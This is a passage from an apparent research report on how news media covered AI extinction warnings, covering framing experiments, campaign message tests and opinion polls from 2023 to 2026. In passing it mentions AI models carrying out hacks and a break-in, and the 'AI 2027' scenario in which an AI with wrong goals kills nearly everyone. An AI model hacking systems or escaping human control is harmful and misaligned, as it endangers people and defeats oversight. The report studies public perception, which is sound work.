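The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that adding a critic makes a story more critical. The subject may determine both the source and the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the developer and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. In the New York Times, 38 percent of articles that quoted only invested people still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal.

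Company and business people appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, and activists appeared in eight. Former employees, the group that Coxon later joined, appeared in 32 articles, more than half of which stressed costs.

Before 2023, a researcher could treat the number of industry sources as a rough measure of how favourable the coverage was. That no longer works well for coverage of extinction, because some of the starkest warnings now come from people at AI companies, and a story that quotes only industry sources can be very alarming. Someone repeating the 2018 study today would have to record what each source said as well as who employed them.

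### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues measured how the language of AI news changed after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. They kept only the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

A program then tagged the sentences with semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind, and has little to do with framing in Entman's sense. The word "warn", for instance, calls to mind someone giving a warning and something they warn about. The researchers chose 19 frames connected with danger and found at least one of them in 37.7 percent of articles published before the launch and 44.8 percent of those published after it.

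This measure of danger is very broad. One of their example sentences, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", contains a warning but no threat to anyone's life. The frames also include theft and arrest, so an article about police catching burglars with AI would count. To deal with this, two of the researchers read 400 of the danger sentences themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from particular uses such as fraud. Threats with no specific harm attached also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 percent.

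Artificial general intelligence, the measured topic closest to the existential-risk argument, came up in about 1.9 percent of AI articles in both halves of the year. But the sites published far more about AI in the second half, so the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100. That increase is more relevant to agenda-setting than the steady percentage, because someone who read everything on the sites would have met the idea nearly seven times as often.

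The total may have risen a little less than it seems. Ryazanov and colleagues call the increase tenfold in their abstract, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold. They also found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out, so it includes coverage of the March letter but almost none of the statement.

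### Why the studies seem to disagree about hype and alarm

Read on their own, the conclusions of these studies seem to conflict. Vicsek and colleagues say leading American newspapers were cautious and did not fuel hype. Nielsen says news coverage helps build the hype, and cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive coverage. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which introduces a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as a "pervasive system". Ryazanov and colleagues found growing alarm.

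Some of this difference comes from studying different outlets in different years. Vicsek's three newspapers are expensive and have paywalls, while Ryazanov's 18 popular sites are free, so the two studies have no outlet in common. Their periods overlap by only one month, with Vicsek's covering a quiet time for AI and Ryazanov's covering the time when the subject took off.

The studies also counted different things. Vicsek's coders judged whole articles, so a frightening paragraph can have little effect on the rating of a mostly positive article. Ryazanov's program judged only individual sentences that mentioned AI. Another study, which both Nielsen and Ryazanov cite, looked only at British headlines from early 2023 and found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger. Headlines have little room for anything in between, so a study of headlines will tend to find more extreme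 coverage than a study of the full articles.

Vicsek and colleagues use "hype" only for grand positive expectations combined with growing attention. By that definition, an article predicting human extinction contains no hype, although many critics of the AI companies would call it the purest example. The definition made little difference to their results, because only a few of their 208 articles mentioned the threat to humanity, but it would matter a great deal in a study of coverage from 2023 or 2026. The articles were "cautious" in the sense that they described what AI could do at the time and made few grand predictions, but more of them stressed benefits (46 percent) than costs (37 percent).

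João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, they call the coverage a "mediated technological drama" rather than hype or alarm. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story they are telling. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common those comparisons were.

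According to Magalhães and Smit, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, even if nobody knows what form it will take. Magalhães thinks this serves the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. A story that reports that superintelligence may kill everyone but leaves out the proposals to stop building it can also make the danger seem unavoidable.

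## Experiments on what readers take from extinction headlines

Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone might start worrying about extinction, stop worrying about deepfakes, or ignore the story. Counting stories can't show which of these happens. Critics of the extinction warnings have mostly feared that readers will stop worrying about harms AI already causes, and framing experiments can partly test whether they do.

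### The distraction claim as an argument

In its 2023 editorial, Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the Washington Post ran a similar piece, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that takes issue with the editorial. The Post quoted critics who said that people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

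1. People have a limited amount of attention to give to problems.
2. Stories about extinction take some of it.
3. They take it from AI's present harms, and not from football or inflation.
4. So concern about present harms falls, and less gets done about them.

Few people would deny the first two premises. The third is much less certain, because a frightening story about AI could just as well make readers suspicious of AI in general, and so more worried about deepfakes.

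An experiment can test a small part of this concern by measuring whether reading about extinction makes people rate present harms as less serious immediately afterwards. It can't show how editors, foundations or legislators divide their attention, which is what many critics had in mind. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was worried about money and legislators' time.

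Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which uses 2023 data, found that people who rejected the one-sentence extinction statement most often objected that other priorities mattered more.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

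Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in subject matter. Five headlines leave little room for reasons, so the experiments tested the effect of the conclusion more than the effect of the argument for it.

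Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. They rated capability (how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome), likelihood over the next ten years, and impact (how significant the outcome would be if it happened). Not every study used all three measures.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance across the three studies. With that many, three or four would pass the usual test of statistical significance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also calculated stricter results that correct for this. The last column of the table uses the stricter results.

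| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
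| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

A change of 0.28 is modest, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on a five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. It also comes from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi came to think had mixed up likelihood with impact.

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. Perhaps this was an effect of contrast rather than lost attention, because a deepfake looks small beside the death of everyone. The same rating rose slightly in the third study, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement instead of one drawn at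 random.

The unweighted average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten. A calculation from the third study's published significance levels suggests that a real fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its ten-point scales. If extinction headlines do displace readers' concern about present harms, the effect right after reading is probably tiny.

### A level of concern and a change in it

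*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release for the study, leads with a different finding, that people worry more about present harms than about extinction. Because this finding describes only how much people worry, it does not show whether extinction headlines make them worry less about present harms, as the distraction claim predicts.

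Suppose, using invented figures, that people who have read no headlines rate AI's capability of causing present harms at 4.0 out of 5 and its capability of causing extinction at 2.5. Adding the changes from the first study gives 4.18 and 2.78. The rating for extinction moved more, but present harms are still rated much higher. If the extinction headlines had instead lowered the rating for present harms to 3.5, the press release's headline would still have been true, but so would the distraction claim.

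"Worry" is also an imprecise word for what participants reported. They rated present harms as more likely than extinction, which is unsurprising because some of those harms are already happening. They rated the two about equal in how much each would matter if it occurred.

A small American study also found no sign of distraction. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people unedited excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Their beliefs about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. The data were about seven times as probable if those beliefs had stayed the same as if they had changed. But the researchers asked readers what AI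 would do to these jobs, not how much they minded.

The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They also asked different questions about safety testing, so some of the shift in those answers may come from the questions. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, and those answers changed most clearly.

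The other 718 people in the study read neutral explainers, some of which described AI in human terms, for example as thinking and making decisions. This wording made almost no difference to their views. Philip Ball may still be right that the phrase "gone rogue" is inaccurate, but reading such language once probably has little effect by itself. However, none of the explainers described a break-in, where the phrase might matter more.

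### Frightening and hopeful versions of the same warning

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford, that comes close to testing whether a source talking to a reporter should give a blunt warning or a gentle one. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

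The fearful article raised readers' estimates of the danger the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk of extinction the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other two articles, which reduced its effect. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the others did. All three articles increased support for regulation of AI by a federal agency, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. This result doesn't support the claim, made in an automatic summary posted beneath Johanna's account, that hope creates greater support for regulation.

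These results give someone campaigning for a pause a reason to choose the fearful version, but they give someone campaigning for a regulator little reason to prefer either. Even the hopeful article told readers about catastrophe, so neither version softened the case. Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

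Another test used real news items. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of the danger, showed each of seven items to 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. *AI X-risk in the news* reports that Yudkowsky's TIME essay raised its readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. The increase for a second TIME article was about 4 points. On a separate question about concern, pieces from CNN and the Economist raised scores by 1.5 points out of ten, slightly more than the 1.3 for Yudkowsky's essay.

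With 50 readers per item, a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The test also had no control group, and readers who answered the same question before and after reading an alarming article could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The essay didn't put readers off, but the test can't show that the essay's bluntness helped.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, reports a test of the full argument at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, the Harvard physics teacher who moderated, then spent 35 minutes asking him to elaborate and raising objections. The audience therefore heard something closer to a long, fair interview than to a headline.

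Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51 to 57 percent, although 54 didn't change their answer. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

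This study also lacked a control group, and the speaker evaluated his own performance. But newspapers write mainly for newcomers, and the newcomers in this study became more worried even though they had heard the objections. That result is somewhat encouraging for Soares. Shlegeris, who wants speakers to acknowledge doubts, could also claim it as support, since Kestin presented the doubts.

### What people say they would do

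Campaigners care more about whether a message gets people to act than whether it frightens them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction don't get people to act, and that campaigns should begin with jobs and children. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly want to "mobilize at least some groups of the public". They also think the risk of extinction is real, and their advice is about how to reduce it.

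In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and more evenly, so it hardly mattered which one people saw. The extinction messages ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

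Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages, so one theme had to finish last even if every message made people a little more willing to act. The study had no control group that saw no messages, so it ranks the themes but doesn't show that any of them, including jobs, had an effect. It also recorded what people expected to do, not what they did.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they have never experienced. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to AI. Jacob Coxon's thread told people they might all die and still reached a huge audience, so a reminder of death doesn't stop people from looking. The theory could still be right, because it predicts that bold warnings catch attention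 and that most people then dismiss them.

Their own focus groups complicate the advice about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with about 3,500 people and eleven harms. It reportedly found that job loss was the harm people raised first on their own, but that it was among the weakest at getting them to act, and that extinction also did poorly on that measure.

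A much larger experiment shows that a message can increase support for political intervention without making people more willing to act themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They gave some participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign.

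Battiston and colleagues then gave participants a link to the real petitions. About 43 percent had said they would sign one, and about 3 percent did. In the control group, slightly more people had chosen the pessimistic petition than the balanced one, but among everyone who signed, 52 percent signed the balanced petition and 36 percent signed the pessimistic one. The 18-message test ranked messages only by stated willingness, so its ranking might also change if it were based on what people did.

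Some advisers recommend starting gently and building up to the full warning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raising catastrophe, including AI acting on its own.

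In the first round, the script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the writers replaced the three men with the story of the break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". This suggests that an incident can persuade people who distrust whoever is giving the warning, and it may be one reason people listened to Coxon's warning weeks later.

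But the writers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, they acknowledged that the danger sounds like a Hollywood movie. Any of these changes could have helped. The writers had assumed from the start that present harms should come first, and Engagious describes no group that heard about extinction first, so that remains a guess. A fair test would give half the participants the same script in reverse order.

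### Beyond a single reading

All of these tests make people pay attention, which a newspaper can't do. Hou's participants earned $16.50, and their answers counted only if they passed a comprehension test. Newspaper readers can skip a story, and the people most likely to skip one about extinction may be those it would have affected most.

None of the studies reports following up with participants weeks later. The effect of reading five headlines might fade within days, or it might build up over months of similar stories, which a one-off experiment would not detect. Most participants also read only one side, whereas on a real front page a story about extinction appears next to others, sometimes including one that dismisses the whole idea as marketing.

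The rating scales have another weakness as a test of the distraction claim. Someone can rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, but attention is limited, so attention to one leaves less for the other. Researchers could test the claim more directly by showing people a news page with room for ten headlines, replacing one about deepfakes with one about extinction, and recording what they open and what they remember the next day.

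The only evidence on foundations and legislators comes from outside the laboratory. In a forum post from late 2023, someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction looked for signs that the warnings of that spring had drawn resources away from work on present harms, and found few. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. Google searches for most critics of present harms, and for their organisations, held steady or increased.

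The evidence from policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI summit the following month, three of the four sessions on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national efforts were better suited to addressing present harms.

Each piece of evidence is weak, as the post acknowledges. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the August money may reflect decisions made before the spring. Interest in AI of every kind was also growing fast, so present harms could have attracted more money and searches than before, but less than they would have without the extinction warnings. The figures can rule out a collapse in funding and searches for present harms, but they can't rule out that these harms received a smaller share of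 a growing total.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, has since said he was wrong. He changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He separates the effect on individual opinion, which they studied, from the effect on groups that lobby for policy, and thinks the evidence doesn't support the fear of distraction in either case. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

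The forum post ends by calling the whole dispute a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would mostly agree on how much attention it deserves. That is true of the underlying disagreement, but a legislator with one hearing to schedule has to choose its subject before anyone agrees about the risks. No experiment on readers can show what that hearing would otherwise have covered.

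## Polls and politicians from 2023 to 2026

Outside the laboratory, the effects of the coverage might appear in opinion polls and in what politicians do. Most polls about AI and extinction can't show these effects, because the pollster asked the question only once, usually while the subject was in the news, and there are no earlier answers to compare. To show a change, a pollster has to ask the question again in the same words.

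### Questions that pollsters repeated

In April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause and Yudkowsky's essay for TIME came out, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. After feedback that the preceding questions might have made people gloomier about AI, YouGov rearranged the survey, put it to 1,000 people and got 46 percent again.

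Concern then fell. YouGov (2023) put it at 43 percent that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 percent for late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. Any effect the 2023 warnings had on public opinion had apparently worn off within about 18 months, and concern was rising again before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

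The change since then is clearest among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to plausibly be chance, since even with only 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would have been about 8 points. But these two polls, three years apart, don't show when liberals changed their minds.

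Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) helps with the timing. Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, though it concerns AI in daily life and not extinction. These are the percentages who said they were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
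| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

The national figure rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since, but the parties have changed places. Between 2023 and 2026, the figure rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The national figure alone does not show that opinions changed during those three years of news about AI.

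Pew asked this question in June, before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so the Democrats' rise was not a reaction to his warning. Readers could easily mistake it for one because Pew published the results on 16 September 2026, eight days after his announcement.

Answers to other repeated poll questions about AI also became more negative before September. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) says attitudes had been improving for two years before that. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year, to 55 percent in March 2026.

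Quinnipiac asked again in late September 2026, after that summer's hacks by AI models and the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's thread. The figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed. This is some evidence that the September coverage did not turn many more people against AI in general. It is weaker evidence about views on extinction, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still think later models might kill everyone.

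Britain offers a more plausible example of coverage changing public opinion. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons for six years to name the top threats to human survival. The share naming AI suddenly rose by 10 points in 2023, after the one-sentence extinction statement made headlines. The timing is consistent with an effect of coverage, but many people also first tried ChatGPT during those months.

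### Three points in a month

Reuters/Ipsos pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after Coxon's thread. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in the September poll, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March.

The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. That margin applies to one poll. A difference between two polls has a larger margin, because either could be off. The usual formula for the margin, with p for each share and n for each sample, is

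1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The Straits Times doesn't say which August poll it means. The likelier one is the poll of 1,215 adults that Ipsos (2026) conducted from 21 to 24 August. That gives

1.96 × √( 0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277 ) ≈ 0.038

The rise is therefore 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Opinion may have improved by as much as 0.8 points or worsened by as much as 6.8. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

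Ipsos also finished a larger poll, of 4,505 adults, on 3 August. If Reuters was comparing the September poll with that one, the margin of error falls to 3.0 points, about the same as the rise. Both calculations favor the claim of a real rise, because they treat the samples as simple random ones and ignore rounding. Shares of 36.4 and 38.6 percent, which differ by only 2.2 points, would also be reported as 36 and 39.

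The rise could be real or due to chance. Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 3-point rise. The fact that September was the highest month adds little evidence, because some month has to be the highest.

### The same fear in different words

In September and October 2026, pollsters variously reported that 73, 63 or 33 percent of Americans feared that AI might end humanity. The figures varied so widely because the pollsters asked different questions and counted different answers.

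Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll that asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about possible consequences of AI's growth and reported how many people called each a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

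| Poll | Subject of the question | Broad count | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, late September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher | 37% "significant" or "almost certain" |
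| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | Not reported | 33% "high risk" |

Most of the gap disappears in the last column. Somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third give a milder answer that a headline writer can include or leave out. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans in a mid-September poll worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That worry covers far more than extinction, so the result shouldn't go in the same table.

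Poll results also depend on the verb in the question. In August 2023, about three-quarters of registered voters told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported. When YouGov asked that year how concerned people were, fewer than half said very or somewhat. Somebody who thinks the danger is possible but unlikely can truthfully answer yes to the first question and "not very" to the second. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it might describe how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be.

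YouGov's April 2023 survey helps in judging such answers because it asked about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. An alien invasion came last, but 25 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about it. The answers were also inconsistent. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46 percent) than about humanity ending at all (43 percent), apparently because naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine.

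People will also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Android Central headlined its report on a Yahoo and YouGov poll with the claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A few may have been thinking of a catastrophe that doesn't require superhuman AI, but many probably answered "likely" to whatever the pollster described.

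Answers to general questions about AI are just as easy to misread. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, leaving almost no one undecided. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier, only 39 percent said its impact was negative, but half were unsure or didn't answer. A reporter who compared the 57 and 39 percent figures directly would wrongly report a collapse in support.

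Support for a pause depends on what other answers a poll offers. Politico found that 48 percent favored pausing development and 31 percent favored continuing. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30 percent of people chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose slowing down. Some of Politico's 48 percent probably wanted a slower pace and chose a pause as the closest available answer.

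Wording doesn't always have this much influence. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. The plain version drew 57 percent support, a version citing the technology leaders' letter drew 61 percent, and one that added the critics' reply drew 60 percent. With about 330 people per version, those gaps could be due to chance. But the version citing the letter had drawn 69 percent in YouGov's first poll, right after the letter came out. The two polls differed in their samples, the surrounding questions, and how recent the letter was.

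Politico also asked about the charge that the warnings are marketing. About half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought they wanted to make their products look powerful. Critics who make this charge therefore haven't persuaded most of the public, despite the space newspapers gave them.

### What else changed

If a future poll shows a clear rise in fear of extinction between August and October 2026, news coverage would be an obvious explanation, but several other things also changed in that period.

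The ABC poll followed the summer's hacks by AI models. In it, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, a larger share than for any other harm in the published results. Most people learned of the break-ins from the news, so coverage played a part in that concern. But accurately describing a break-in influences the public in a different way from deciding how often to repeat a prediction.

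In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Age could explain part of this gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. Yet in June 2025, 51 percent of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and only 27 percent expected a negative one. If using AI makes people both more impressed and more frightened, growing use could raise fear of extinction even without news coverage.

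A third possibility is that Republicans took their cues from President Trump, who has backed fast development of AI. Many people take their views on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already trust. Republican concern did fall after he returned to office, but it had already dropped from 59 to 55 percent between 2023 and 2024. A Fox News poll also complicates this explanation, because very conservative voters were the most worried group. In March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 63 percent of them were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters.

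Perhaps conservatives dislike being ruled by machines but associate warnings about "the end of the human race" with liberals. That association may also have grown stronger after March. By late September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

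Liberals may have turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may answer every question about AI more negatively, including those about extinction.

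American party leaders can't fully explain the public concern, however. Public First, which ran Politico's poll, asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. People in the five countries outside the United States had seen many of the same news stories, but there are no earlier results for comparison, so they may have felt this way for years.

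The news does not seem to have left Americans feeling better informed either. In April 2025, 47 percent told Quinnipiac that they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI. In March 2026, 45 percent said so (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), although hostility to AI had risen sharply in between.

A pollster could rule out some of these explanations by questioning the same people before and after a burst of coverage. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how about 1,300 randomly recruited Americans answered identical questions in the late winter of 2026 and again that summer. A third round could at least show whether opinion changed after September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Comparing them with those who hadn't would help less, because people who were already worried are more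 likely to follow such news.

### An experiment with real newspapers

The strongest causal evidence that news moves public discussion comes from an experiment on subjects other than AI, which Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published in *Science* in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets, and in each round a few agreed to run stories on the same broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject, then randomly picked one for the stories and used the other as the control.

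The stories prompted about 13,000 additional Twitter posts about the policy area over the week. King, Schneer and White describe this as an increase of 62.7 percent relative to one day's volume. Spread evenly over the seven days, the increase was about 9 percent a day, which is still a lot for a handful of small outlets.

The random timing makes this result convincing. When discussion rises after a news story, the rise may be due to the event the story describes, but events could not have affected which week the researchers picked at random. The result makes it very likely that the far heavier coverage of September 2026 increased discussion of extinction. It can't be used to estimate the size of that increase, because the researchers deliberately chose quiet weeks, and one more article adds less when many people are already talking about the subject. They also studied public posts, and somebody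 who posts about a warning may be mocking it.

### The White House briefing and "AI 2027"

Researchers cannot randomly assign news coverage to presidents. It helps to separate whether officials encountered the coverage, which they often reveal themselves, from whether it led them to act differently.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky's essay in TIME came up at a White House press briefing the day after it was published. Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted its prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She joked about Doocy's delivery and described government work on a coordinated approach to AI's risks, which was under way before Yudkowsky wrote the essay.

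President Biden signed an executive order on AI seven months later. By then ChatGPT had become a success, Hinton had resigned, the extinction statement had come out, and the White House had met with the heads of the AI companies. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. With so many influences, nobody can say how much an essay or a question about it contributed to the order.

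Vice President J.D. Vance read one of the sources himself: "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research while racing against China. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the technology, though only a small group of them hold the power. Because it is a story, "AI 2027" can show how a system might come to have the wrong goals and how people might fail to stop it, which news reports usually leave out.

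Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario in the New York Times when it came out. Critics focused on its dates, and some argued that the forecasting model behind them would predict rapid progress almost regardless of the data. Kokotajlo's central estimate was already a year later than the title suggests, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. Each detail added to a story makes the danger easier to picture but that exact sequence of events less likely, a weakness that YouGov's respondents also showed in 2023.

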